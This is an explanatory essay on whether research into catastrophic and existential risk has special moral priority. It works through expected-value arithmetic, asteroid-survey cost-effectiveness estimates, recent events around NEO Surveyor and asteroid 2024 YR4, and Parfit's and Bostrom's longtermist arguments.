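# Does research on catastrophic risk have special moral priority?

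## What it means to give research on catastrophe moral priority

Research on catastrophic risk aims to detect, understand or prevent events that could kill a large share of humanity or all of it. Its subjects include nuclear war, severe pandemics, asteroid and comet impacts, supervolcanoes, abrupt climate change, and the misuse or failure of new technologies. Physicists of the Manhattan Project may have done the first such scientific study. Some of them suspected that a nuclear explosion could ignite the atmosphere and kill everyone on Earth. Before the first test, the physicists worked through the known physics and found ignition very unlikely, as Baum and Barrett (2018) recount in *Towards an Integrated Assessment of Global Catastrophic Risk*. In the 1980s other scientists studied nuclear winter, in which smoke from burning cities blocks sunlight and crops fail worldwide. Since around 2000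 philosophers, economists and risk analysts have increasingly treated all these dangers as one field.

Money, careers and public attention devoted to research on catastrophic risk are unavailable for other work. The ethical question is whether the scale of the harm this research might prevent gives it a moral claim on those resources that a study of paint durability or prime numbers lacks. People disagree partly over facts and values, and partly because they mean different things by "priority".

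Research on catastrophe here means detecting threats (surveys that look for asteroids, for instance), understanding them (how much smoke a nuclear war would produce and what it would do to harvests) and developing defences, such as a prototype vaccine. Stockpiling food or dismantling warheads also reduces risk, but it isn't research because it doesn't produce knowledge. Writers draw this line in slightly different places. *Value of GCR Information* (Barrett, 2017) counts vaccine development as a direct intervention and keeps "research" for work that reduces uncertainty about risks and remedies. This report compares research on catastrophe with low-stakes applied work, which would make some product or service a little better, and with curiosity-driven science, which people pursue for the knowledge itself. These categories are based on the aim of the research, which is an imperfect guide to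 its results, since a study in pure biology may one day lead to a vaccine.

### How bad a catastrophe has to be

A global catastrophe is an event that kills a large share of humanity, but authors set very different thresholds. Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, require at least 5 billion deaths. A 2016 report by the Global Challenges Foundation and Oxford's Global Priorities Project, covered by ScienceAlert, uses about a tenth of the world's population. Nick Bostrom and Milan Ćirković, who edited the 2008 volume *Global Catastrophic Risks*, set a much lower threshold. Baum (2009), in *Review of: Global Catastrophic Risks*, gives it as roughly 10 million deaths or $10 trillion in damage, though Baum and Barrett later describe it as a range that starts at ten thousand deaths.

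The influenza pandemic of 1918 killed 50 to 100 million people, or 3 to 5 per cent of the world's population, according to estimates cited in Beckstead's *The Long-Term Significance of Reducing Global Catastrophic Risks* (2015). It counts as a global catastrophe under the 10-million-death threshold but falls well short of the other two thresholds. Two people who agree on every forecast can therefore give very different odds of a global catastrophe this century if they use different thresholds. Baum and Barrett regard all the numerical thresholds as arbitrary. They think what matters is the long-term course of civilisation afterwards, which might be extinction, survival at a permanently lower level, or recovery.

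An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or another permanent destruction of humanity's long-term potential. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, gives two reasons not to define it simply as extinction. Humanity will die out eventually, so only premature extinction is relevant, and some outcomes that leave people alive could be about as bad. A nuclear war might reduce the survivors to subsistence, with no advanced civilisation ever emerging again. A totalitarian regime with the right technology might permanently control the whole world. Greaves also notes that philosophers dispute whether premature extinction would be enormously bad, or bad at all, so calling it a "catastrophe" already takes a side in that dispute.

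The US Congress chose the narrower meaning of "existential risk" in the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022 (govinfo, *Title 6—Domestic Security*), where the term covers only human extinction. The Act defines "global catastrophic risk" more broadly, with no minimum number of deaths, to include any event serious enough to significantly harm or set back civilisation globally. Congress also ordered the Department of Homeland Security and the Federal Emergency Management Agency to coordinate an assessment of these risks, with a report within a year and another every ten years. This is a modest example of a government giving this kind of research separate status.

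The field is limited to credible risks, meaning those supported by evidence or a well-understood mechanism rather than merely imagined. In the 1940s, physicists thought the risk that a nuclear explosion would ignite the atmosphere was worth calculating, and it lost most of its credibility once they had done so. People disagree about how much support a risk needs before it deserves funding.

### Money, duty and exemption from limits

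Someone who says that research on catastrophe should have priority may mean that funders should give it a larger share of their budgets than they do now. That presupposes that somebody chooses topics in advance. Sundaram (2023), in *Existential Risk and Science Governance*, describes an old contrast in science policy between directing researchers towards the subjects that an authority judges most beneficial and safe, and leaving them to an unregulated market of ideas. Sundaram thinks both pictures neglect how far scientists' own culture and self-governance steer their work. It might also be right for funders to give a larger share to catastrophe prevention as a whole, but not to research on it. As Barrett points out, making the reduction of these risks a high priority "is not a sufficient guide for action", because a funder still has to divide the money between direct interventions and the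 research that would inform them.

A claim about duty applies to individual researchers. Suppose a virologist can work on either pandemic preparedness or a cosmetic treatment. If she has a duty to work on preparedness, she does wrong by choosing the cosmetic treatment. This is a much stronger claim than that preparedness would be the better choice. A case for bigger budgets does not establish such a duty, because a society can be obliged to spend more on vaccine research without any particular mathematician being obliged to work on it. Sundaram asks how much of the responsibility for existential risk belongs to "the scientific community", which Sundaram takes to include governments, funders, universities, companies and professional bodies as well as individual scientists. With so many parties involved, it is hard to say what one person's share requires.

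The most demanding claim is that research against catastrophe may override rules that bind all other researchers, such as those on consent, laboratory safety and danger to third parties. In the best-known episode of scientific self-restraint, scientists treated a possible danger to the public as a reason to restrict research. In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms. Although nobody had been harmed, Paul Berg of Stanford and his colleagues asked their field to defer some of the experiments voluntarily until a conference could meet. Berg conceded that the pause might delay or even end some worthwhile work, and as far as anyone can tell researchers kept to it. The conference, held at Asilomar in California in 1975, recommended that laboratories match their containment to the estimated risk of each experiment. Anyone who wants an exemption for catastrophe research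 has to explain why the hope of preventing a danger should loosen the same restrictions.

A person can accept one of these claims and reject the others, but a reason given for one can also support another, even if its author didn't intend it to. Longtermism is the view that positively influencing the long-term future is a key moral priority, and some longtermists argue for more spending on catastrophe because extinction would prevent an enormous number of future lives. Shulman and Thornley object that this argument "overshoots", because a government that acted on its premise would not only spend more on prevention but also impose extreme sacrifices on people now alive for tiny reductions in existential risk.

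### Expected value and two projects

Most arguments about budgets run on expected value, the sum of the values of the possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. For an action *a* with possible consequences *c*:

EV(*a*) = Σ P(*c*) × V(*c*)

In Baum and Barrett's fuller version, V adds up welfare across all places and times, giving a life in a distant century the same weight as one today. To keep the arithmetic simple, we use one life saved as the unit and leave out future generations for now.

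Suppose a foundation has one grant to give. Project A is a piece of applied medical research that will save 100 lives for certain. Project B is a search for a hazard. There is a 1-in-10,000 chance that the hazard is on its way, it would kill 10 million people (enough for a global catastrophe only on the lowest of the thresholds above), and with warning people could stop it. B therefore has a 1-in-10,000 chance of averting 10 million deaths:

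10,000,000 × 1/10,000 = 1,000 expected lives

On these figures B is ten times better than A. But 1,000 lives is the value of the whole search, and the foundation is deciding about something smaller. What it needs is the marginal value, the value added by the next unit of money or work. Suppose other funders already support the search, and that if the hazard is real they would find it without this grant 99 times in 100. The grant's own chance of making the difference is then 1 in a million:

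10,000,000 × 1/1,000,000 = 10 expected lives

Now A is ten times better, although the catastrophe is as bad as before. The projects are equally good if the grant has a 1 in 100,000 chance of making the difference. A forecaster could easily be wrong about that chance by a factor of ten in either direction, so high stakes alone do not settle which project has priority.

Baum and Barrett build the same point into their measure of cost-effectiveness. They take the probability of global catastrophe without the action, subtract the probability with it, divide by the cost, and multiply by the severity of a global catastrophe, X:

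cost-effectiveness = X × (P without the action − P with it) / cost

When a funder compares two ways of preventing global catastrophe, X is the same for both and cancels out, at least if the catastrophes are equally severe and the loss is finite. X does not cancel out in a comparison with Project A, which prevents no catastrophe. Ranking catastrophe research against ordinary research therefore requires an estimate of X, and Barrett reports published estimates of the value of preventing a global catastrophe that range from $10 billion to infinity.

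Research also differs from other ways of saving lives because a finding protects nobody until someone acts on it. The value of information is how much we can expect it to improve our decisions. Barrett lays this out as a decision tree in which a funder decides whether to pay for research, then whether to pay for a defence. The research is generally worth most when it has a substantial chance of changing the second decision.

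The value of the search in Project B depends on whether a defence is possible and how much it costs. Suppose the money for the defence would save 2,000 lives elsewhere. The defence would save 1,000 lives in expectation, so without the search the funder should not build it. A perfect search would let the funder build it only in the 1-in-10,000 case where the hazard is real, which makes the search worth nearly 1,000 lives. Now suppose the money would save only 500 lives elsewhere. Without the search, the funder should build the defence, for an expected net gain of 500 lives. A perfect search would raise that gain to nearly 1,000, because the funder would almost certainly learn that there is no hazard and could spend the money elsewhere. The search is then worth about 500 lives. If no defence is possible, the search is worth nothing to this decision. Real searches are imperfect, so these figures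 are upper limits. Barrett also uses perfect information to set an upper limit on what to spend on reducing uncertainty.

### Degree and kind

A funder who chooses B because it scores higher on this calculation gives it priority in degree. Research on catastrophe is then judged on the same scale as everything else, and it ranks lower whenever its expected benefits are smaller. Special priority is a moral claim that research has because it addresses catastrophe, beyond what its expected benefits justify on that scale.

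The two views lead to different choices when grant A is expected to save 100 lives and grant B, for research on catastrophe, is expected to save 10. A funder who believes only in priority in degree chooses A. A funder who accepts both figures and still chooses B believes in special priority and needs to justify it. The justification might be that a death in a catastrophe matters more than ten times as much as a death elsewhere, or that people have a duty not to leave humanity undefended, however few lives the research is expected to save.

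Someone who argues that B would also lower the risk of extinction, and that extinction would prevent trillions of future lives, is raising V in the formula. However large V becomes, it is still measured on the common scale, so the argument is about degree. Baum and Barrett give a harder case, a choice between saving one life for certain and a one-in-ten-billion chance of preventing human extinction. If only present people count, the gamble saves less than one expected life, because fewer than ten billion people are alive. If future generations also count, the gamble seems far better, and the reasoning of Bostrom and of the philosopher Derek Parfit supports that view. Baum and Barrett call the question open, because saving one person may also have effects that persist into the distant future.

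### Four positions

Longtermists, including Bostrom in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), hold that so much value lies in the future that even small reductions in existential risk have enormous expected value. Others, including Shulman and Thornley, hold that ordinary cost-benefit analysis is enough to show that governments should spend far more on preventing catastrophe for the sake of people now alive. Defenders of precaution and responsibility hold that people who create or can foresee a grave danger have duties to guard against it, and that these duties do not depend on a calculation of expected benefits. Opponents of special priority hold that research on catastrophe should compete with other research on the same terms.

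## The asteroid example and how its value is calculated

Arguments about research on catastrophe often start with asteroids. About 66 million years ago, an asteroid some 10 kilometres wide struck near Mexico's Yucatán Peninsula, and about 75 per cent of species died out, including every dinosaur except the birds. Since the 1990s, astronomers have searched for asteroids that might cause a similar catastrophe for humans. These surveys, known as Spaceguard, are a useful example for philosophers because their cost is roughly known, the risk is fairly well measured, and they have produced results. Both supporters and critics of longtermism cite them.

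### How a survey saves lives

An asteroid survey detects asteroids but cannot deflect them. Astronomers photograph the sky repeatedly, pick out the points of light that move against the stars, and calculate each object's orbit. They then project the orbit forward to see whether the object will hit Earth. So far, they have found no large asteroid on a collision course.

An asteroid survey is valuable because it has a small chance of finding a large asteroid on course for Earth, possibly decades before impact. Governments would then have time to try to deflect it. If they couldn't, they could still build shelters, store food and evacuate the areas at greatest risk. Without a warning they could do none of this. A survey may therefore be well worth its cost even if it finds nothing.

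Newberry (2021), in *How cost-effective are efforts to detect near-Earth-objects?*, put this reasoning into a formula:

cost per life saved = Cost / (P × D × A)

- Cost is the money spent on the survey.
- P is the probability that an asteroid of the relevant size hits Earth in the next century.
- D is the number of deaths to expect if it does.
- A is the chance that advance warning averts those deaths, whether people deflect the asteroid or find ways to survive it.

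Newberry estimates P without using anything the survey found, because a funder in the early 1990s had to decide before the survey was done, when an impact was still a real possibility. Putting today's much lower probability into the formula would make the survey look nearly worthless, even though the survey is the reason the probability is now so low.

For asteroids between 1 and 10 kilometres wide, Newberry takes P to be 1 in 5,000, from the record of past impacts. D comes from a NASA report of 1992, which estimated that such an impact could kill a quarter of the world's population. With an average population of 7.5 billion, that is about 1.9 billion people. That is enough for a global catastrophe on every threshold given earlier except Shulman and Thornley's. A is a placeholder of 1 in 20. The surveys had cost about $600 million, so:

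$600 million / (1/5,000 × 1.9 billion × 1/20) = $600 million / 19,000 ≈ $31,600 per life

This sum counts only the people whom the impact and its aftermath would kill, so it does not depend on human extinction or the value of future generations. Newberry notes that US government programmes commonly value a statistical life at around $9 million, and by that standard $31,600 is very cheap. It compares less well with the best charities. In *The case for strong longtermism*, Greaves and MacAskill (2021) estimate that insecticide-treated bednets in malarial regions save a life for about $4,000, roughly an eighth of the cost.

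The formula assigns no value to finding no threat, even though that finding can save a funder the cost of an unneeded defence. Newberry sets that benefit at about zero, which seems fair for large asteroids because no government was about to build a defence against an asteroid that nobody had seen.

Newberry's method adapts one from a 2007 article by Jason Matheny on reducing the risk of human extinction. Matheny estimated the cost-effectiveness of a hypothetical plan to detect all near-Earth asteroids over the next century and deflect any that threatened us. Newberry instead used the cost of surveys that astronomers had already carried out, and left out the cost of deflection. This omission matters less than the full price of a deflection mission would suggest because, as Greaves and MacAskill point out, we would pay for deflection only in the very unlikely event that a survey found a threatening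 asteroid. If a mission cost $100 billion and there were a 1-in-5,000 chance of needing it, the expected cost would be $20 million, a thirtieth of what Newberry takes the surveys to have cost.

### How far the answer moves

Newberry calls the report a working draft that probably contains errors, and describes the death toll as highly uncertain. The calculation uses the same death toll for every asteroid from 1 to 10 kilometres wide, although smaller ones are far more common and would generally do less damage. Newberry had even less evidence for the value of A, since nobody had ever averted an impact, and chose 1 in 20 partly for that reason. Matheny had assumed that a defence would work half the time, according to AI Impacts' *Costs of extinction risk mitigation*. If A is 1 in 2, past surveys saved lives at about $3,200 each, which is slightly better value than bednets.

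The cost is also uncertain. Newberry also cites a 2013 estimate of about $70 million, with a warning that it may omit some costs, and Greaves and MacAskill use $71 million for the work up to 2012. At $70 million, with A back at 1 in 20, the cost per life drops to about $3,700. A funder comparing past surveys with bednets would therefore have to decide which cost estimate to use before considering the ethics.

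Including extinction makes the range much wider. Newberry's second calculation concerns asteroids at least 10 kilometres wide, which had a 1-in-1.5-million chance of hitting Earth in a century. It assumes a 1 per cent chance that such an impact would kill everyone, and a future of 10<sup>14</sup> lives if nothing does. Longtermists also consider far larger numbers. D is then 1 per cent of 10<sup>14</sup>, or 10<sup>12</sup> lives, and past surveys cost about $18,000 per life. Greaves and MacAskill use Newberry's 1 per cent and 1 in 20, but with their lower cost they get 0.05 lives per $100, or about $2,000 per life.

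Whether to pay for more searching depends on its marginal value, which neither figure measures. Astronomers have already found nearly all the large asteroids. Newberry guesses that finding the rest would cost $1.2 billion, and puts the remaining chance of a hit by one between 1 and 10 kilometres wide at 1 in 120,000 over the next century. The expected loss is about 16,000 lives, so the search would cost $75,000 per life saved. But this calculation leaves out A, which amounts to assuming that a warning would certainly save everyone. If A is set to 1 in 20, as it was earlier, the cost rises to about $1.5 million per life. This is still below the $9 million per life that US agencies use, but it is hundreds of times the cost of saving a life with bednets.

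For the remaining asteroids over 10 kilometres wide, the two works start from the same $1.2 billion, the same probability of 1 in 150 million and the same 10<sup>14</sup> future lives. Newberry's sum is:

$1.2 billion / (1/150 million × 10<sup>14</sup>) ≈ $1,800 per life

Greaves and MacAskill also multiply by the 1 per cent chance that an impact causes extinction and the 5 per cent chance that warning averts it:

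$1.2 billion / (1/150 million × 1/100 × 1/20 × 10<sup>14</sup>) ≈ $3.6 million per life

The extra terms make the answer 2,000 times larger. The search costs less than half as much per life saved as bednets on Newberry's figure, but about 900 times as much on Greaves and MacAskill's.

Part of the gap comes from different readings of one number, the 1 in 150 million that both take from *The Precipice*, a 2020 book by the philosopher Toby Ord. Newberry treats it as the chance of an impact that wipes out humanity, in which case multiplying by 1 per cent again would be a mistake. Greaves and MacAskill treat it as the chance of a collision, which fits the other figures better. Before the surveys the chance of a collision was 1 in 1.5 million, and it should have fallen about a hundredfold once astronomers had covered over 99 per cent of the sky for asteroids this large. Even on Newberry's reading,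 the calculation still omits the chance that a warning helps. Including it raises the cost to about $36,000 per life, so with 10<sup>14</sup> future lives the remaining search is less cost-effective than bednets on either reading. Greaves and MacAskill accept that this example does not support strong longtermism if the future is that small, and they base their case on larger estimates.

| What astronomers search for | Inputs | Cost per expected life |
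|---|---|---|
| 1–10 km, past surveys, no future generations | Newberry: $600 million, A = 1/20 | $31,600 |
| | The same with a cost of $70 million | $3,700 |
| | The same with A = 1/2 and a cost of $600 million | $3,200 |
| Over 10 km, past surveys, 10<sup>14</sup> future lives | Newberry: $600 million | $18,000 |
| | Greaves and MacAskill: $71 million | $2,000 |
| 1–10 km, remaining asteroids, no future generations | Newberry: $1.2 billion, A left out | $75,000 |
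| | The same with A = 1/20 | $1.5 million |
| Over 10 km, remaining asteroids, 10<sup>14</sup> future lives | Newberry: $1.2 billion, A left out | $1,800 |
| | Greaves and MacAskill: $1.2 billion, with both extra terms | $3.6 million |
| Bednets, for comparison | Greaves and MacAskill | $4,000 |

In *The scope of longtermism*, Thorstad sets out the longtermist's argument for Spaceguard before criticising longtermism more broadly. The preprint puts the cost at about $7 per future life, based on a cost of $70 million, 10<sup>13</sup> future lives, one impact every 6,000 centuries and a one-in-a-million chance that an undetected impact causes extinction. Those inputs actually give about $42,000. Leaving out the 1-in-6,000 chance of an impact gives $7.

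On Newberry's inputs, asteroids between 1 and 10 kilometres wide would kill an average of 3,800 people a year without any survey. Almost every year would have no such deaths, but about once in 500,000 years there would be 1.9 billion. Boslough (2019) calls average deaths per year a "flawed and confusing" measure, and says planetary defence experts use it as a stand-in because nobody can objectively quantify irreplaceable losses, or losses that set off further losses. Boslough grants that it is fairly easy to estimate and that it counts people equally, whatever their nationality or economic value. According to the B612 Foundation's *A Look at the 2017 Updated Report*, a NASA expert team worked on a similar basis in 2017, comparing the cost of possible missions with the lives each would save, averaged over the whole Earth and very long periods.

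Extinction is even harder to value with this method. The essay *Defending the Only Home That We Have Ever Known* raises the possibility that the human race might be of infinite value, at least to us. But if we use an infinite value in the formula, any survey with any chance of preventing extinction is worth any finite price, so the formula can't help a funder choose between a good telescope and a bad one.

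### What the search has found

Under Spaceguard, astronomers had tracked over 95 per cent of near-Earth asteroids at least 1 kilometre wide by 2021 and, very probably, all of those over 10 kilometres. The estimated chance of an impact in the 1-to-10-kilometre range fell from 1 in 5,000 to 1 in 120,000 per century. The estimate fell only because astronomers learned the paths of nearly all these asteroids and found that none of the tracked ones is on course to hit Earth.

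In *Evaluating Investments in Asteroid Detection Technologies to Prevent Catastrophic Impacts on Earth*, Palley, Jose and colleagues built a decision tree with more than 200 branches to work out which telescopes are worth buying. The University of Virginia's Darden School of Business, where one of them teaches, reports that asteroids of 500 metres or more now pose less of a threat in total than those of 140 metres or less. There are fewer large asteroids, and astronomers have found almost all of them, but almost none of the estimated 150,000 small ones. A small asteroid could kill millions of people if it hit a large city.

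Palley and colleagues found that the answer depends mainly on how much money one is willing to spend to save a life. They priced the Vera Rubin Observatory in Chile at $700 million, which is worth paying if a life is worth more than $1.18 million. Adding NEO Surveyor, a space telescope that NASA is building to find asteroids, is worthwhile if a life is worth more than $3 million. Both thresholds are well below the $14.2 million at which the US road safety agency values a life. But Palley and colleagues priced NEO Surveyor at $800 million, and NASA has since committed to $1.2 billion. If the threshold rises in proportion, it becomes about $4.5 million. The telescope would still be worth buying by official US standards, but it would be poor value compared with bednets.

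These results complicate the use of asteroids as an example. The original surveys looked for objects that could kill a quarter of humanity or more. The next telescope will mainly protect people from city-scale or regional disasters, which fall below most thresholds for a global catastrophe. Anyone who thinks research on catastrophe has special priority would have to say whether that priority still covers asteroid searches.

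NEO Surveyor has had a difficult history despite broad support. NASA cut its funding in the 2022 and 2023 budgets. The cuts caused layoffs, delayed purchases and pushed the project's most expensive years into a period of high inflation. Dreier (2022), in *NEO Surveyor is confirmed*, blames them for the rise in cost. In December 2022 NASA formally committed to the mission, with a launch in 2028. The White House later proposed deep cuts to NASA science for 2026, which put NEO Surveyor among the missions at risk until Congress rejected the proposal in January 2026, according to The Planetary Society's *A new hope* (2026). In April 2026 the White House proposed cutting NASA's science programme by 46 per cent for 2027, as Stahl (2026) reports in *84 NASA missions at risk under new proposal*.

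Meanwhile, engineers have kept building the telescope, NEO Surveyor. Its sunshade reached the assembly site in Colorado ahead of schedule in May 2026, and technicians were inspecting it in July, according to NASA's *NEO Surveyor's Sunshade Gets Inspected*. From space, the telescope will be able to look for asteroids in the direction of the Sun, which is harder from the ground. Congress has told NASA to find 90 per cent of near-Earth objects at least 140 metres wide. *Planetary Decadal Embraces Planetary Defense, Endorses NEO Surveyor* reports that Amy Mainzer, who directs the survey, said in 2022 that this would take about ten years from launch with NEO Surveyor and decades without it.

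### A warning and a test of the remedy

The asteroid warning system had its first serious use in 2025. On 27 December 2024 a NASA-funded station in Chile discovered the asteroid 2024 YR4. A month later the estimated chance that it would hit Earth in December 2032 passed 1 per cent. Two days after that, the International Asteroid Warning Network sent its first formal warning to the United Nations' space office, according to Space Daily's *On January 27, 2025, asteroid 2024 YR4 crossed the 1% impact-probability threshold* (2026). By February the estimate had reached 3.1 per cent, but further observations then ruled out an impact.

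The estimated chance of an asteroid impact commonly rises before falling to zero, as Bruce Betts of The Planetary Society explains in Discover's *Asteroid 2024 YR4 Won't Strike the Moon in 2032*, though in this case the public probably saw a growing danger followed by an embarrassing retreat. Suppose early observations show only that an asteroid will cross somewhere along a line 100 Earths long, with every point equally likely and Earth somewhere on the line. The chance of a hit is 1 in 100. Better observations shorten the line to 33 Earths. If Earth is still on it, the chance is now about 3 in 100, although the asteroid has not changed course. Usually the line keeps shrinking until Earth is no longer on it, and the chance falls to zero.

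The same thing then happened with the Moon. By June 2025 astronomers put the chance of a lunar impact at 4.3 per cent. An impact would not have seriously endangered people on Earth, but it might have damaged satellites (Strickland 2026, *New data shows asteroid 2024 YR4 will narrowly miss the moon*). The asteroid had faded from view, and most astronomers expected not to see it again until 2028. But a team using the James Webb Space Telescope spotted it in February 2026 and showed that it will miss the Moon by more than 20,000 kilometres (ESA, *Asteroid 2024 YR4 will not impact the Moon*). The February measurements also rule out any impact on Earth or the Moon for at least 100 years (Farnocchia 2026, *Thermophysical characterization of the potentially hazardous near-Earth object 2024 YR4*).

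2024 YR4 is about 61 metres wide. In 1908 an asteroid of roughly that size exploded over Siberia and flattened about 2,000 square kilometres of forest. An explosion of that size over New York or Shanghai would kill millions, but it could not end civilisation. The 2024 YR4 episode is therefore evidence that astronomers can find a small asteroid, warn governments and withdraw the warning once they know more, but it is not evidence about whether people could survive or prevent a large impact.

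Evidence about prevention came from a different mission, NASA's DART. Deflection had not yet been tested when Astronomy's *An asteroid impact could wipe out a city* appeared in March 2022. That September, NASA deliberately crashed the DART spacecraft into Dimorphos, a moon about 160 metres wide that circles a larger asteroid, and shortened its orbit by about half an hour. Neither body threatened Earth.

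DART is a good reason to raise Newberry's placeholder for A, at least for small asteroids that astronomers find many years ahead. It is much weaker evidence about the asteroids in the extinction calculation. An asteroid 10 kilometres wide has about a quarter of a million times the volume of Dimorphos, and a spacecraft like DART would barely affect it. With less than a year's warning, no one could do much to prevent an impact, according to Asa Palley of the Darden School.

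### What makes the example clean

Asteroids have a set of features that other catastrophic risks rarely share in full:

- Scientists have measured how often impacts happen. They can read the frequency from the record of past impacts and check it against a count of the asteroids in nearby orbits. Open Philanthropy (2013), a funder that looked into asteroid detection as a possible cause, calls the risk "extremely quantifiable" and contrasts it with nuclear war.
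- Physicists understand how asteroids move. The Webb team settled where 2024 YR4 would be nearly seven years in advance.
- The threat comes from outside. Asteroids do not respond to our defences as an enemy would, and searching for them doesn't make an impact more likely. (Deflection is different, because somebody could misuse it.)
- Detection is cheap compared with the harm at stake, and the large bills for deflection or shelters arrive only if a survey finds something.
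- There is a plausible remedy. Since DART, we know that people can change the path of at least a small asteroid.

These features mainly support the estimate of P, the probability of an impact. They give less support to the estimates of the death toll and of the chance that a warning helps, and the chance that a large impact would cause extinction remains an assumption. Newberry doubts that even a very large impact would necessarily cause extinction, because people live in many different environments and have technology that might help them survive.

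Thorstad supposes, for the sake of argument, that funding Spaceguard was the best thing Congress could have done with the money in the early 1990s, and that its benefits to the distant future far outweighed any alternative. But Thorstad objects that such cases are "quite special", so accepting the argument in this case is not by itself a reason to accept it for other risks.

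## The case from the size of the future

Whether an asteroid search is good value for money depends heavily on how many future lives one counts. Longtermists count all of them. To explain why, Bostrom quotes a passage from *Reasons and Persons* in which Parfit (1984) compares three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of the world's population, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Each is worse than the one before. Parfit thought most people would see the greater difference between peace and the 99 per cent war, but he believed the difference between the two wars was very much greater.

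With about 8 billion people alive, a war that kills 99 per cent of them causes 7.9 billion deaths, and killing everyone adds only 80 million more. But the survivors of the 99 per cent war could have descendants, and a war that kills everyone removes that possibility. Parfit points out that the Earth should stay habitable for at least another billion years, while civilisation began only a few thousand years ago. If civilisation's whole possible history were a single day, only a fraction of a second would have passed so far.

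Parfit expected two very different groups to agree with him. Classical utilitarians would agree because of the happiness that future people would otherwise have had. The second group sees little value in a mere sum of happiness and cares about science, art and progress towards a just world. They would agree because the highest achievements of these kinds probably lie in future centuries.

Parfit seems to have been right about what most people think. In *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) surveyed 2,507 people in Britain and the United States. Respondents thought humanity should prevent its own extinction, but they did not think extinction was uniquely bad compared with a near-extinction from which humanity could recover. More of them thought extinction was uniquely bad when the species was an animal. These findings don't refute Parfit's own view, but they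 do mean that longtermists can't base their case on common opinion.

The comparison also depends on whether the survivors of the 99 per cent war could rebuild. If they never could, that war would be an existential catastrophe too, and the gap between the two wars would shrink. A longtermist funder therefore has a reason to fund research on how societies recover from disasters, as well as on how to avoid them.

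### Bostrom's sum and his rule

Bostrom turns the comparison into arithmetic. He assumes that most lives have positive value, that the value of lives adds up, and that it makes no difference when a life occurs or whether the person already exists. If a billion people can live on Earth at any one time, for a billion years, and each lives for about a century, then:

10<sup>9</sup> people × 10<sup>9</sup> years / 100 years per life = 10<sup>16</sup> lives

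Now suppose some project lowers the risk of existential catastrophe by one millionth of one percentage point, which is 1 in 100 million:

10<sup>16</sup> × 1/10<sup>8</sup> = 10<sup>8</sup> = 100 million expected lives

This sum leaves out space settlement and conscious minds that run on computers. Bostrom includes both and gives 10<sup>52</sup> lives as a lower bound. Assuming only a 1 per cent chance that this bound is correct, he values a reduction in existential risk of one billionth of one billionth of one percentage point at 10<sup>20</sup> lives, though his inputs give 10<sup>30</sup>. One might argue, he writes, that even the tiniest reduction in existential risk is worth more than saving a billion lives for certain.

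If so, a better paint could compete with research on catastrophe only through its side effects on existential risk, not through its ordinary benefits. Bostrom thinks that even if we saved a billion lives, the indirect effect on existential risk, good or bad, would almost certainly matter more than the lives themselves. Ordinary science has such side effects too, since a theorem or a new material may one day make a dangerous technology safer or easier to build. To rank catastrophe research first, a longtermist has to believe that research aimed at existential risk reduces it more than these side effects do.

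Bostrom proposes a rule, which he calls maxipok, of maximising the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome without an existential catastrophe. Maxipok favours a grant that would raise that probability from 80 to 80.1 per cent over one that would leave it unchanged but make everyone richer. Bostrom offers it only as a rule of thumb for people acting out of impersonal concern for humanity, and accepts that there are other moral ends. His practical reason is that altruism is scarce, so people should use it where it does the most good.

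Maxipok is easy to confuse with maximin, the rule of choosing the action whose worst possible outcome is least bad. We can never remove existential risk completely, so the worst possible outcome of every action includes the end of humanity. Under maximin, we should therefore choose whatever is best if we are doomed, which Bostrom says would mean that we should all start partying.

Bostrom also gives reasons that don't depend on adding up happiness. He quotes the philosopher Robert Adams, who sees the human future as a shared project to which we owe some loyalty. He also argues that we may be badly confused about what is valuable, and that later generations can work it out and act on it if humanity survives with its abilities intact. These reasons support the view that preventing extinction is important, but they don't measure how important, so they can't show by themselves that it outranks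 everything else.

The risks that most concern Bostrom are much harder to measure than the risk from asteroids. He thinks extinction from natural causes is extremely unlikely within a century, and that most of the danger comes from technologies people may develop. He reports that estimates of 10 to 20 per cent for total existential risk this century are fairly typical among those who have studied the question, though they rely heavily on subjective judgement.

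### Three estimates of future lives

The size of the future matters to a funder only if the funder can influence it. Greaves and MacAskill therefore compare the good a society's spending can do within the next century with the good it can do after that. They use bednets, which save 0.025 lives per $100, as a rough upper limit for the next century. If another way of spending $100 has a much larger expected benefit after that century, the decision should depend mainly on the far future.

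The size of that benefit depends on the expected number of future lives. Greaves and MacAskill use three estimates:

- **10<sup>24</sup>, their main estimate.** They believe any reasonable figure is at least this high, because people may settle other planets or create conscious digital minds.
- **10<sup>18</sup>, their low estimate.** This is what one gets from a one-in-a-billion chance that biological humans fill the Solar System, where 10<sup>27</sup> people could eventually live. It gives no weight to digital minds or to settlement beyond the Solar System.
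- **10<sup>14</sup>, their restricted estimate.** Here humanity never leaves Earth and lasts about a million years, as a typical mammal species might, with 10 billion lives in each century.

The main estimate can be so high because an expected value depends heavily on very large possibilities, even unlikely ones. If we start from an estimate of 10<sup>14</sup> lives and assign a 50 per cent chance to a future with nobody in it, the estimate only halves. If we instead add a 1 per cent chance of a trillion people per century for 100 million years, it becomes about 100 times larger. A 0.01 per cent chance that biological humans fill the Milky Way would add 10<sup>32</sup> lives, far more than the main estimate.

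For the same reason, the main estimate rests almost entirely on scenarios that nobody can test. Greaves and MacAskill partly sympathise with this complaint, so they repeat their calculations with the smaller numbers. Even 10<sup>14</sup> may not be the lowest defensible figure, since it assumes that we survive for a very long time. *The Moral Case for Long-Term Thinking* (Greaves, MacAskill and Thornley, 2021) reaches the same figure from a 0.1 per cent chance that humanity lasts a billion years. A later section discusses whether the risks of later centuries should reduce these estimates.

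### Why the effects might last

Most of what we do today will probably have no predictable effect in a thousand years. Greaves and MacAskill accept this for many decisions. If it were true of every decision, the number of future people would not affect what we should fund.

Greaves and colleagues answer that some states of the world persist. They compare the world to a golf ball on a windy green. The wind rolls the ball back and forth, so a small push now makes no difference to where it will be in an hour. But if the ball drops into a hole, it stays there, so a small push near the edge can affect where the ball is for the rest of the game.

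Extinction is the clearest case of a persistent state, because humans would almost certainly not evolve again. Survival is persistent too, though less so. If future lives would be good on average, survival is also much better than extinction. So if a project this decade makes extinction slightly less likely, its benefit doesn't fade the way a new road's does. With 10<sup>14</sup> future lives, lowering the risk by 1 in 100 million adds a million lives in expectation.

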